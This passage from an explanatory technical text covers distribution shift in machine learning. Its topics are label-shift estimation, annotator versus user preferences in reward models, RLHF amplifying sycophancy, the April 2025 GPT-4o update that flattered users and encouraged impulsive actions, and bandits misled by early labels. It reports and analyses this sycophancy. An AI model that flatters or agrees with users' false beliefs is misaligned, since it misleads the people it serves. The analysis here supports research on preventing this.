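There is one such equation for each possible prediction i. The developer estimates the left side by counting predictions on unlabelled live cases. The terms P₀(ŷ = i | y = j) come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the system gives each prediction for each true label on held-out early cases. The live frequencies P₁(y = j) are the only unknowns. The alarm formula is the solution when there are two outcomes.

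The predictor can be biased or inaccurate, but every live outcome must also occur in the early data, and the confusion matrix must be invertible. The matrix is not invertible if, for example, the system gives the same mix of predictions for two diseases. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as both samples grow, with larger errors when the matrix is close to non-invertible. Dividing each label's live frequency by its early frequency gives importance weights for retraining. In the detector example, these are 0.04 for positives and 1.96 for negatives. Sampling error can make a weight negative, so Lipton and colleagues set any negative weight to zero.

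They also recommend a balanced early set when a developer can choose which cases to label but doesn't know the live frequencies. So a half-positive set can be a sensible design, as long as the developer doesn't mistake its base rate for the live one.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, had earlier proposed a method that uses the scores themselves instead of counts of predictions. It starts from the early base rate and repeats two steps:

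1. Correct every live score using the current estimate of the live base rate.
2. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate.

Suppose the detector scores every flagged case 0.90 and every other case 0.10. The first average is 0.116 × 0.90 + 0.884 × 0.10 = 19.3%. Correcting the scores with that figure lowers the average to 10.2%. Repeating the correction with each new average gives 7.0%, and the estimate gradually settles at 2%. This is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard procedure for fitting a model when some data are missing. Here the missing data are the live labels.

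Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion matrix method, using neural networks trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives. On artificial data where 10% of the test cases were positive, EM put the share of positives at 14.7% and the confusion matrix put it at 18.1%. Accuracy rose from 90.1% without correction to 93.6% with EM and 93.1% with the confusion matrix, close to the 94.0% they got with the true base rate. On diabetes data with 20% positives, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3% with EM and 74.4% with the confusion matrix.

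Correction slightly reduced performance, from 87.0% to 86.9%, when the base rate had not changed. Both teams therefore suggest testing for a change before correcting. Under label shift, this test can be as simple as comparing early and live alarm rates, which are 50% and 11.6% for the detector.

Zhang (2026) writes in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that these two approaches still dominate the field, and proposes an alternative that beat EM on two standard image collections. The evidence for all three methods has a common weakness. Saerens and colleagues changed the base rate by leaving out cases from one class, and Lipton and colleagues changed it by resampling images. This guarantees label shift, so the experiments show how well the methods work when their main assumption holds, but not how often it holds in practice.

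### When live cases are milder

The assumption holds if experts sample at random from all positives and, separately, from all negatives. It usually fails if they pick severe or already suspected cases. Doctors call the result the spectrum effect, meaning that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the range of patients it is used on.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, the test has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. From these figures, a family doctor whose patients have a 10% infection rate would calculate that 78% of positive results are correct. But in a second study, in the general population, the test has 72% sensitivity and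 92% specificity, so only 50% are correct. The doctor's estimate is wrong despite using the correct base rate, because patients with mild infections are harder to tell apart from healthy ones.

The detector can go wrong in the same way. Suppose 2% of live cases are still positive but most are mild, so sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% while specificity stays at 90%. Of 10,000 live cases, the detector flags 120 positives and 980 negatives, an alarm rate of 11%. A developer who still assumes 90% sensitivity would estimate the base rate as (0.11 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 1.25%. The developer would then calculate that 10.2% of alarms are correct, close to the true 10.9%, but would think the detector misses about 12 positives when it actually misses 80.

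Specificity may change too. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about a third showed a significant link between a disease's prevalence and the test's sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. If the lower figure held as the base rate fell from 50% to 2%, the detector's specificity would rise to about 95%. With 60% sensitivity, the alarm rate would then be 6.1% and the estimated base rate about −5%. In a large sample, a negative estimate is at least a clear sign that the assumption has failed.

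Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the alarm formula can give badly wrong results when a developer reuses error rates. He had language models judge two other models' answers to biology questions. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.80 for the detector here. For one judge, this quantity was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one case, using the same error rates for both models made the corrected comparison confidently favour the less accurate model.

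Live hate speech also differs from the early examples. Tonneau and colleagues tested detectors using average precision, which summarises the share of flagged posts that are truly hateful across all thresholds. Detectors averaged 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. The lower base rate alone would explain some of that drop. But political hate was more common in the random tweets than in academic datasets for eight of the twelve languages and countries, and detectors did better where the tweets and datasets had similar targets (a correlation of 0.76). This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just twelve comparisons and some had very few hateful tweets (31 for Kenya).

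A developer can partly check the assumption without live labels. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the early cases to match the estimated live frequencies, then testing whether their inputs resemble the live inputs. The alarm rate alone is not enough for this check, because a base rate of 1.25% fully accounts for an alarm rate of 11%. A full set of scores might show the mild cases as an unexpected cluster in the middle of the range.

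Labelling some live cases is more reliable. If 15.5% of alarms are right, labelling a random sample of 300 alarms would give an estimate within about 4 percentage points of that figure. Missed positives are much harder to measure. In the example with mild cases, a random sample of 300 unflagged cases would contain only about three missed positives.

### Label shift combined with other shifts

As with the spam filter earlier, unlabelled cases alone can't show which shift occurred. The detector's 11.6% alarm rate implies a base rate of 2% under label shift. Under input shift, the early scores need no correction, and the same alarm rate implies a base rate of 19.3%. If both shifts occurred, the base rate could be anywhere in between.

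Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, studies this combination. He writes the live frequency of each pair as

p₁(x, y) = p₀(x, y) · a(x) · b(y)

where a(x) changes how common each input is and b(y) changes how common each label is. Setting a(x) to 1 gives label shift, and setting b(y) to 1 gives input shift. Tasche extends the EM method to this case and to numerical labels, such as prices. But he also notes that unlabelled live inputs do not determine the two factors without further constraints.

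*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) adds a constraint of that kind. It assumes that cases with the same label and the same value of a recorded feature, such as age, look as they did before, but it lets the base rate change by a different amount for each value of that feature. For example, a disease might become more common among older people and rarer among younger ones, leaving the overall base rate unchanged. In simulations of such shifts, the method outperformed both the confusion-matrix and likelihood approaches, though the developer still has to choose the right feature.

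*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) is a broader comparison of methods for predicting a classifier's accuracy after a shift. Under label shift, a method based on the confusion matrix stayed reliable even when the shift was large, but an adaptation of EM did worse than a naive baseline. That reverses the ranking in Saerens and colleagues' experiments, though the task was different. No method could compensate for severe input shift.

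Sometimes an outcome disappears because the live labelling standard has no category for it. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) examines tumour classifiers moved between groups of patients whose doctors used different labelling standards. A method derived from EM failed to detect that one subtype could not occur under the new standard. The researchers had to learn this from the documentation of how the doctors assigned labels.

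## Labellers who judge differently from users

An early group can ask for the same things as later users and receive the same answers, but still give misleading labels. This mismatch is a reward shift. Chatbot developers are especially exposed to it because many of their labels come from hired annotators who judge answers to questions someone else asked.

### Four problems that people call label noise

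People often use "label noise" to mean anything unreliable about labels. The term covers at least four different problems, and collecting more labels solves only one of them, random error.

Random error occurs when a labeller misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button. Suppose each labeller independently picks the worse of two answers 30% of the time. A majority vote of three labellers is then wrong 22% of the time, and a vote of eleven is wrong 8% of the time. Adding more labellers brings the error rate close to zero.

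Labellers can share a bias unrelated to quality, such as a liking for long answers. If the bias leads each labeller to pick the worse answer 60% of the time, a majority vote of eleven labellers is wrong 75% of the time, and adding more labellers raises that rate.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions could bias annotators' judgements. For example, an annotator who has spent weeks reading distressing material might start to favour more soothing answers. These effects average out if they vary independently and centre on a stable preference, but not if they persistently push in one direction. The paper offers a way to look for this bias but does not measure it.

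Errors that average to zero in the long run can still cancel slowly when labellers share them. If the errors of any two labels have a correlation of 0.05, averaging 1,000 labels reduces error only as much as averaging about 20 independent ones (1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.05)).

Careful people can disagree because they want different things. One may want a short answer and another a detailed one, and neither is mistaken. More labels from the same group give a better estimate of how opinion divides within that group, but opinion among users may divide differently.

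Finally, a label can measure the wrong thing. A click on a headline, for instance, reflects curiosity but is only weak evidence that the reader valued the article. Collecting more clicks gives a more precise measure of curiosity, but a developer who wants to know whether readers valued the article needs different data.

Labeller mistakes and real disagreement can look identical in the data. If 70% of labellers choose one answer and 30% choose another, the 30% may have made a mistake, or they may really prefer the second answer. The usual way of training a reward model doesn't distinguish between the two.

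### How a pooled preference can reverse

Developers often show a labeller two answers and ask which is better. To turn these choices into scores, they commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means that each answer wins half the time, and a gap of 1 means that A wins 73% of the time. Suppose a share p of labellers prefer A, and write P for the probability that the model predicts. Training minimises the average loss

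−p ln P − (1 − p) ln(1 − P)

which is lowest when P = p. The reward model therefore learns a gap of ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose that 70% of labellers but only 40% of users prefer answer A. The reward model learns a gap of ln(0.7 / 0.3) = +0.85, but the gap that matches users' preferences is ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41. A system that always picks the higher-scoring answer will show everyone A, so 60% of users will get the answer they like less, compared with 40% if it showed everyone B.

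More labels from the same people wouldn't reveal the mistake. The 95% margin of error around +0.85 is about ±0.14 with 1,000 comparisons and about ±0.014 with 100,000, so the developer would become more confident in a gap with the wrong sign.

Labellers and users can prefer different answers even when everyone judges carefully. Suppose 80% of specialists and 30% of beginners prefer answer A to answer B. If specialists make up 80% of labellers, 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70% of labellers prefer A. If specialists make up only 20% of users, 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40% of users prefer A. A developer who recorded labellers' expertise could reweight the labels and switch everyone to B. Better still, the system could show A to specialists and B to beginners, which would give only 28% of users the answer they like less.

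### When a few people care much more

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as expertise in the example above. They show that hidden context can also cause trouble when labellers and users are the same people, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly.

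One example is a chatbot that helps students apply to American universities. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This saves most students a minor inconvenience, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford university.

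Suppose 80% of students have high incomes and lose 1 point of benefit by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = +3.2 points. But only 20% of students prefer the answer that mentions it, so the reward model scores that answer 1.39 lower than the alternative. If the poorer students gained only 2 points, the comparisons would be the same, but the average benefit would be −0.4 and the chatbot would be right to leave the grant out.

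Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that sees only comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit, even with unlimited data. They also show that, when there are many possible answers, Bradley-Terry training ranks them by their Borda count, a voting rule that averages how often each answer would beat each of the others. This ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer, as simple random error would. The two rankings can differ when hidden context matters much more for some answers than for others, as income does for the Pell Grant.

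Giving more weight to strong preferences isn't always safer, and Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They recommend finding the answers on which hidden context has a large effect. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, and a wide range may mean that labellers are judging by different standards.

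One experiment trained reward models on a dataset in which half the labels rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of them. A version that predicted a range of scores for each answer, and ranked answers by a score near the bottom of that range, did so on 13%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%. A wide range reveals disagreement among labellers, but a developer still needs data from users to learn which side users take.

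### A shared bias that training enlarges

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Labellers can encourage it without meaning to, because they may find an agreeable answer kinder or share the prompt writer's false belief.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training turns this bias into behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly while keeping it close to its original behaviour. In an idealised form, it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring answers.

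Suppose 62% of labellers prefer an answer that agrees with a false claim, which gives that answer a score advantage of about 0.5. Before training, the model agrees with the claim 20% of the time, so the odds are 1 to 4. With β = 4, training multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4, so the model then agrees 65% of the time. A modest bias among labellers has more than tripled the rate of sycophancy. This happens even if the reward model captures the labellers' preferences perfectly. In practice, the reward model may also become less accurate as training changes the answers it scores.

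Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a false suggestion or an unjustified challenge from the user to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

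The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts, where stronger training would usually help. The 30% to 40% figure comes from prompts written to provoke sycophancy, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary conversations. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would bring the rate of agreement back to 20%. But the developer would need a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement.

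### Experts and crowdworkers: different labels, same ranking

Hiring experts is a common response to unreliable labels. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines how much difference this makes. It mainly uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale.

The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons. To avoid breaking these ties, Jha concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where both experts agreed and both crowdworkers agreed. The experts' label still differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these, and on 9.2% they chose opposite winners. But both sets of labels ranked the six models in the same order. On a second dataset, where a benchmark's creators and recruited experts had judged the same answers, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time, and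 their labels again produced identical rankings.

Crowdworkers and experts can disagree on individual comparisons and still rank two models the same way, because the ranking depends only on totals. Suppose experts prefer model X's answer to model Y's in 550 of 1,000 comparisons, and crowdworkers reverse 46 of X's wins and 46 of Y's. The two groups disagree on 9.2% of comparisons, but X still wins 550.

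In the MultiPref data, the reversals didn't cancel completely, and switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. The ranking stayed the same partly because most neighbouring models were far enough apart. One pair was separated by only 0.8 points, and Jha calculates that it had a 38% chance of swapping places. The chance that at least one model would move was 28% for this ranking, but it would be about 86% with ten models and almost 100% with twenty. An identical order among six models is therefore weak evidence that experts and crowdworkers are interchangeable.

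The individual labels matter more for training, because a reward model learns which features of an answer tend to win, not each model's total. In the example of X and Y, suppose that in all 92 reversed comparisons the crowdworkers chose the longer answer and the experts chose the shorter one. X's total would stay at 550, but a reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels would give more weight to length than one trained on the experts' labels. A chatbot trained with the first reward model would tend to write longer answers.

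Jha conjectures that reward models inherit such differences but did not train any to test this. The closest evidence is that three language models acting as judges all agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Developers who report that an AI judge "agrees with humans" should therefore specify who those humans were.

The 9.2% doesn't measure the effect of expertise alone. Individual experts disagreed half the time, so a second pair of experts would probably sometimes have reversed the first pair's judgment. Jha had only two experts per comparison and couldn't check how often this would happen.

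### AI models and users as labellers

Developers also use AI models to supply labels, because they are cheaper than people. This works only if the models' labels favour the same qualities that users do. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, tested whether language models can identify what earns votes on the question-and-answer sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions and sorted the answers to each question into four levels by votes. They prompted models from four families to write answers aimed at each level, and scored the real and generated answers for logic, emotion and expressiveness.

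When the models aimed for more votes, they added more claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Among the real answers, emotion and expressiveness were more strongly linked to votes, and explicit reasoning had a weak negative link. A rule for predicting votes based on the models' answers did not work on real ones, with correlations between −0.10 and −0.04. Showing the models a real answer from the target level reduced the differences by 27% to 49%. Removing and rewriting over-explained passages reduced them by 54% on average.

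The models misjudged what earns votes, but their answers weren't necessarily worse. A moving story can win votes from passing readers without helping the person who asked, and an early answer has more time to collect votes. If the aim is to help that person, votes measure the wrong thing. The models wrote answers rather than labelling them, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about AI labellers.

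Another option is to ask the users themselves. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, which can cover topics that no hired annotator knows. But users have no particular reason to choose carefully. A company also can't easily test them with questions whose answers it already knows, because users decide what to ask.

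Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer a fraction μ of the time, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, chooses it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time. A user with attentiveness 0.2 picks it 55% of the time, barely better than chance. After enough choices, the company can estimate each user's attentiveness and drop the least attentive users.

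Cai and Li tested filtering on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. They kept the 80% who seemed most attentive, trained a model on those users' choices, and compared it with the original model. On one set of prompts, filtering raised the trained model's win rate from 63% to 67% in one simulation and from 58% to 64% in another. On a second set, the win rate rose from 67% to 73% and from 67% to 68%. Filtering didn't help when both answers came from the same model, because attentive users then had no stronger model to prefer.

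The simulation used a single reward model to make every attentive choice, so all attentive users had the same taste. A real user who prefers the weaker model's plain style might look careless. Cai and Li recognise that a fully attentive user whose true preference rate is 60% behaves exactly like a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 whose true rate is 100%. Unless the company knows something about the user's tastes, a filter meant to remove random error could also remove a minority's opinion.

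### Training for preferences that may shift

A developer who can't get labels from users can still prepare for the possibility that users may disagree with labellers. One method is distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the model to perform as well as possible in the worst case across a range of possible live data similar to the early data. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives differences between annotators, selection bias and drift as reasons to apply the method to human preferences.

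Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, allow for three changes: in the mix of user groups, in the prompts, and in which answer people prefer. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model and derives the score gap from the chatbot's own probabilities. For a pair that a labeller decided in favour of A, the ordinary loss at a score gap of d is ln(1 + e^(−d)). It keeps falling as d grows, so a single label can push the gap up without limit. Flipping the label would add d to the loss. If up to a share ρ of labels might flip, the worst-case loss for a positive gap is

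ln(1 + e^(−d)) + ρd

When ρ is below 50%, this is lowest at a gap of d = ln((1 − ρ) / ρ). The best gap is 2.94 if 5% of labels might flip and 0.85 if 30% might. When ρ is 50% or more, the best gap is zero, and the model treats the two answers as equally good.

The same reasoning applies to the pooled example, where 70% of labellers and 40% of users prefer A. Suppose the developer knows only that between 40% and 100% of users prefer A. A positive gap does worse than a gap of zero if the true figure is 40%, and a negative gap does worse if it is 100%, so the safest gap is zero. If the system then shows each answer half the time, 50% of users get the one they like less, compared with 60% if the developer trusts the labellers. Robust training can therefore limit the damage from misleading labels, but the developer would need labels from users to reduce the figure to 40%.

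In experiments, the gains have been modest. Jian and Yang trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and measured how accurately it picked the preferred answer after simulated shifts. When preferences changed, accuracy was 82.9% with DPO and 85.4% with their method, and in the worst-performing group it was 78.2% and 82.3%. With all three shifts together, their method raised average accuracy from 82.6% to 85.3%. Strangely, when preferences changed, the part of the method designed for that shift reached only 83.3% by itself, while the part designed for changed prompts reached 85.0%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making the model less sensitive in general.

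Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, trained models to write text that scored well on a mix of 10% anger and 90% fear, then scored them on other mixes. Rewards fell steadily for ordinary methods as the mix moved away from the training mix, and fell less for robust methods.

Another of their tests was closer to a real change of labellers. They trained models on the preferences of an AI reward model and tested them on people's choices from a different dataset. The win rate was the share of these choices on which training had moved the model towards the answer that people preferred. For a model with one billion parameters, it was 72.1% with DPO and 77.3% with the best robust method. For one with eight billion, it was 72.9% and 78.0%. But the robust method used a different algorithm, REBEL, which reached 73.8% and 75.0% without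 any added robustness, so robustness itself accounts for 3.5 points of the gain in the smaller model and 3.0 in the larger.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Users had reacted favourably to the update, but OpenAI's own experts were uneasy about it. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and more recent data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself.

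One of the changes was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 2 points lower in user ratings. If ratings carry 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If they carry 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, so the model learns to flatter even though neither signal has changed.

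Before the launch, the automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy either, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI decided against holding back the update on the experts' impressions alone, and launched it because users had reacted positively.

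The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said it had been wrong to launch the model.

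The ratings recorded how people felt about an answer soon after reading it, and OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The main problem was therefore that the label measured the wrong thing, and a shared liking for agreement probably made it worse. The user test was also small, but a larger one with the same ratings would mostly have measured the same approval more precisely. It is uncertain how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and gave no figures for the ratings or for the effect of each change.

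OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy to the tests a model must pass before release. It also committed to blocking launches over concerns about behaviour, even when A/B tests look good, and said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Whose judgement is the truth

The GPT-4o episode partly supports trusting experts over users. The experts sensed that something was wrong but did not identify it, and live users helped expose the problem within days. The user judgements that misled OpenAI were quick ratings of single answers.

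Experts are better judges than users when a user can be satisfied with a wrong answer. A patient may give a thumbs-up to reassuring medical advice that a doctor would recognise as dangerous. Someone with a false belief is also less likely to reward an answer that corrects it. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people label the answers to their own prompts than when independent labellers do it. If so, the arrangement that Cai and Li recommend has a drawback that their simulation couldn't detect.

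Users' judgments should count for more than experts' when the right answer depends on the user's circumstances or taste. An expert can check whether a travel plan is accurate, but not whether the traveller would enjoy it. Experts also disagree with each other, at a rate of 50.1% in Jha's data, and a few specialists at one company can't represent hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI concluded that a single default personality couldn't suit all of them, and planned to give users more control.

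Developers can avoid much of the conflict by asking experts whether an answer is true and safe, and users whether it met their needs, instead of asking either group for an overall verdict. When the consequences take time to appear, developers can ask users again later. For example, a person who asks whether to quit their job can rate the tone of the reply immediately, but may need months to know whether the advice was good.

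Some conflicts would remain, because a user might still be pleased with a flattering answer a year later while an expert thinks it did them harm. The developer then has to decide whether the system should aim for the user's approval or for the user's welfare as someone else understands it. More labels can't settle that decision, though they can show how many people are in this position.

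## Why early labels can be worse than none

Misleading early labels can do lasting harm, even if a system collects live feedback after launch. If the labels make a good action look bad, the system may avoid that action and never collect the feedback that would correct the mistake.

### How UCB decides what to try

The simplest example is a two-option bandit. Suppose the article page has only two stories and treats all visitors alike. It shows each visitor one story and records a loss, where lower is better. If the stories' true losses are 0.5 and 0.4, each visitor who sees the worse one adds 0.1 to the page's regret.

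The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) is a standard way to choose between them. It tries whichever option could still plausibly be best. When lower costs are better, it gives each option the score

mean cost − √(2 ln t / n)

and picks the lowest. Here t is the number of the current round and n is how many times the rule has observed that option. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as observations accumulate, but ln t grows slowly, so an option that the rule has neglected eventually gets another chance.

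Suppose that by round 1,000 the page has shown one story 800 times, with an average loss of 0.40, and another story 200 times, with an average loss of 0.50. Their scores are 0.40 − 0.13 = 0.27 and 0.50 − 0.26 = 0.24. UCB picks the second story, despite its worse average, because it subtracts more when there is less evidence about a story.

From a cold start, this exploration adds little regret. If one option is worse by d, UCB largely stops choosing it once its bonus has shrunk to about d, which takes around 2 ln T / d² tries in T rounds. Each try adds d to the regret, so the total is around 2 ln T / d, which grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

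### How early labels stop exploration

Zhang and colleagues show how a warm start can make this rule fail. Suppose editors give option 1 a cost of 0.5 and option 2 a cost of 0.6, while live readers give them costs of 0.5 and 0.4. For simplicity, the costs never vary. The developer has n early labels for each option and counts them as live observations when running UCB.

Option 1's score is always below 0.5, so UCB can't choose option 2 until option 2's score is below 0.5 too:

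0.6 − √(2 ln t / n) < 0.5, which requires t > exp(0.005n)

The system therefore does not try the better option for at least exp(0.005n) rounds. The actual delay is longer because option 1 also has a bonus. The table gives this lower bound and the actual delay, along with the regret that builds up before the first try and the regret of a cold start over the same number of rounds.

| Early labels per option | Minimum delay (rounds) | Actual delay (rounds) | Warm-start regret | Cold-start regret |
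|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 148 | 12,500 | 1,250 | 96 |
| 2,000 | 22,000 | 211,000 | 21,000 | 200 |
| 4,000 | 485 million | 541 million | 54 million | 400 |

More early labels make the problem worse. UCB's bonus allows for random error, which shrinks as labels accumulate, but not for the possibility that editors and readers disagree. With 4,000 labels per option, UCB has a very precise estimate of editors' opinions and uses it as an equally precise estimate of readers' opinions.

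If the editors had been right and option 2 had given readers a loss of 0.6, the warm start would have had no regret over these periods, and the cold start would have had the same regret as in the table. So compared with a cold start, 1,000 accurate labels per option reduce regret by 96, while 1,000 misleading ones increase it by about 1,150.

Zhang and colleagues' version uses a larger bonus, 2√(ln t / n), with early costs of 0.5 and 0.5 + Δ/2 and live costs of 0.5 and 0.5 − Δ/2. They prove that the system does not choose option 2 for at least exp(Δ²n/16) − 1 rounds and that its regret is at least of order Δ exp(Δ²n/16). In the example Δ is 0.2, so the delay is about exp(0.0025n), or 22,000 rounds for 4,000 labels. The larger bonus halves the exponent, but the delay is still exponential in the number of labels.

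When the number of early labels is of order 1/Δ³, the warm start's regret is at least of order Δ exp(1/Δ), compared with about 1/Δ for a cold start, ignoring logarithms. For example, if n = 16/Δ³ and Δ is 0.1, the developer has 16,000 labels per option and the warm start's regret is at least about 1,100. When Δ is 0.05, there are 128,000 labels per option and the regret is at least 12 million, even though readers' and editors' costs for option 2 are now only 0.05 apart.

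### Why the system does not correct itself

The damage depends on live feedback covering only the chosen option. Suppose live feedback included both options' costs in every round, and the page picked the option with the lower average over early and live data. With 4,000 early labels per option, option 2's average would fall to 0.5 after 4,000 rounds, and the regret would be about 400 instead of 54 million.

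The direction of the error also matters, because the system won't test a good option that early labels underrate but will test a bad option that they overrate. If editors had given option 2 a loss of 0.4 and its true loss for readers were 0.6, UCB would show it, record the higher loss and begin to switch within 4,000 rounds.

Simple fixes help too little. A developer could count the early labels as rounds too, which makes the bonus larger, but Zhang and colleagues calculate that this shortens their minimum delay by only n rounds. They add that extra randomness can help but isn't enough alone. For example, suppose the page usually shows the story with the lower average but picks one at random for 1% of visitors. Option 2 then gets one visitor in 200, so 4,000 live tries take about 800,000 rounds. The regret by then is about 80,000, which is far below 54 million, but a cold start with UCB would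 have accumulated only about 240.

Thompson sampling has a similar problem. It chooses each option with the probability that the option is the best one, given the system's current beliefs. *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier proofs that Thompson sampling's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds if the starting beliefs are badly wrong.

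### Two worlds with the same early data

A better-designed rule would not necessarily avoid these failures. In *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, Cheung and Lyu (2024) proved that, without further knowledge, no rule can guarantee that it will use early data when they are accurate and ignore them when they are not. Their proof compares two worlds in which the early data are the same but the live results differ.

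Suppose the page now measures reading time, so higher is better, and individual visits vary around each story's average with a standard deviation of one minute. In early data, story 1 averages 2.00 minutes and story 2 averages 1.95. In the matching world, the averages are the same for live readers. In the reversed world, live readers still average 2.00 minutes on story 1, but they average 2.05 on story 2.

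Over a million visitors, UCB with a cold start shows the worse story roughly 9,000 times in either world and loses about 450 minutes of reading time. Now take a rule that relies on the early data and, in the matching world, shows story 2 to only 100 visitors on average. It loses just 5 minutes there. The cost in the reversed world follows in four steps:

1. The early data and story 1's live results are the same in both worlds. Only live visits to story 2 can reveal which world the system is in.
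2. In the matching world, the rule gets about 100 such visits. The standard error of their average is 0.1 minutes, as large as the difference between the worlds.
3. The rule therefore often acts in the reversed world as it would in the matching one. A standard inequality puts the chance that it shows story 2 to no more than half of the visitors in the reversed world at 30% or more.
4. When that happens, at least 500,000 visitors see a story that is worse by 0.05 minutes, a loss of 25,000 minutes. Averaged over all cases, the loss is at least about 7,500 minutes.

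The 30% comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much evidence the data give for one world over the other. For normally distributed results with a standard deviation of 1, each live visit to story 2 contributes half the squared difference between the averages, or 0.1² / 2 = 0.005, so a hundred visits contribute 0.5. By the inequality, two error probabilities add up to at least ½e^(−0.5), or about 0.30: the chance of showing story 2 to most visitors in the matching world, and the chance of not doing so in the reversed world. The first is at most 0.02%, because the rule shows story 2 only 100 times on average, so the second must be at least about 30%.

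More early data would not change this. Each early label is equally likely in both worlds, so it adds nothing to the divergence. Even a developer who knew the early averages exactly would face the same choice between saving up to 445 minutes in the matching world and risking thousands in the reversed one.

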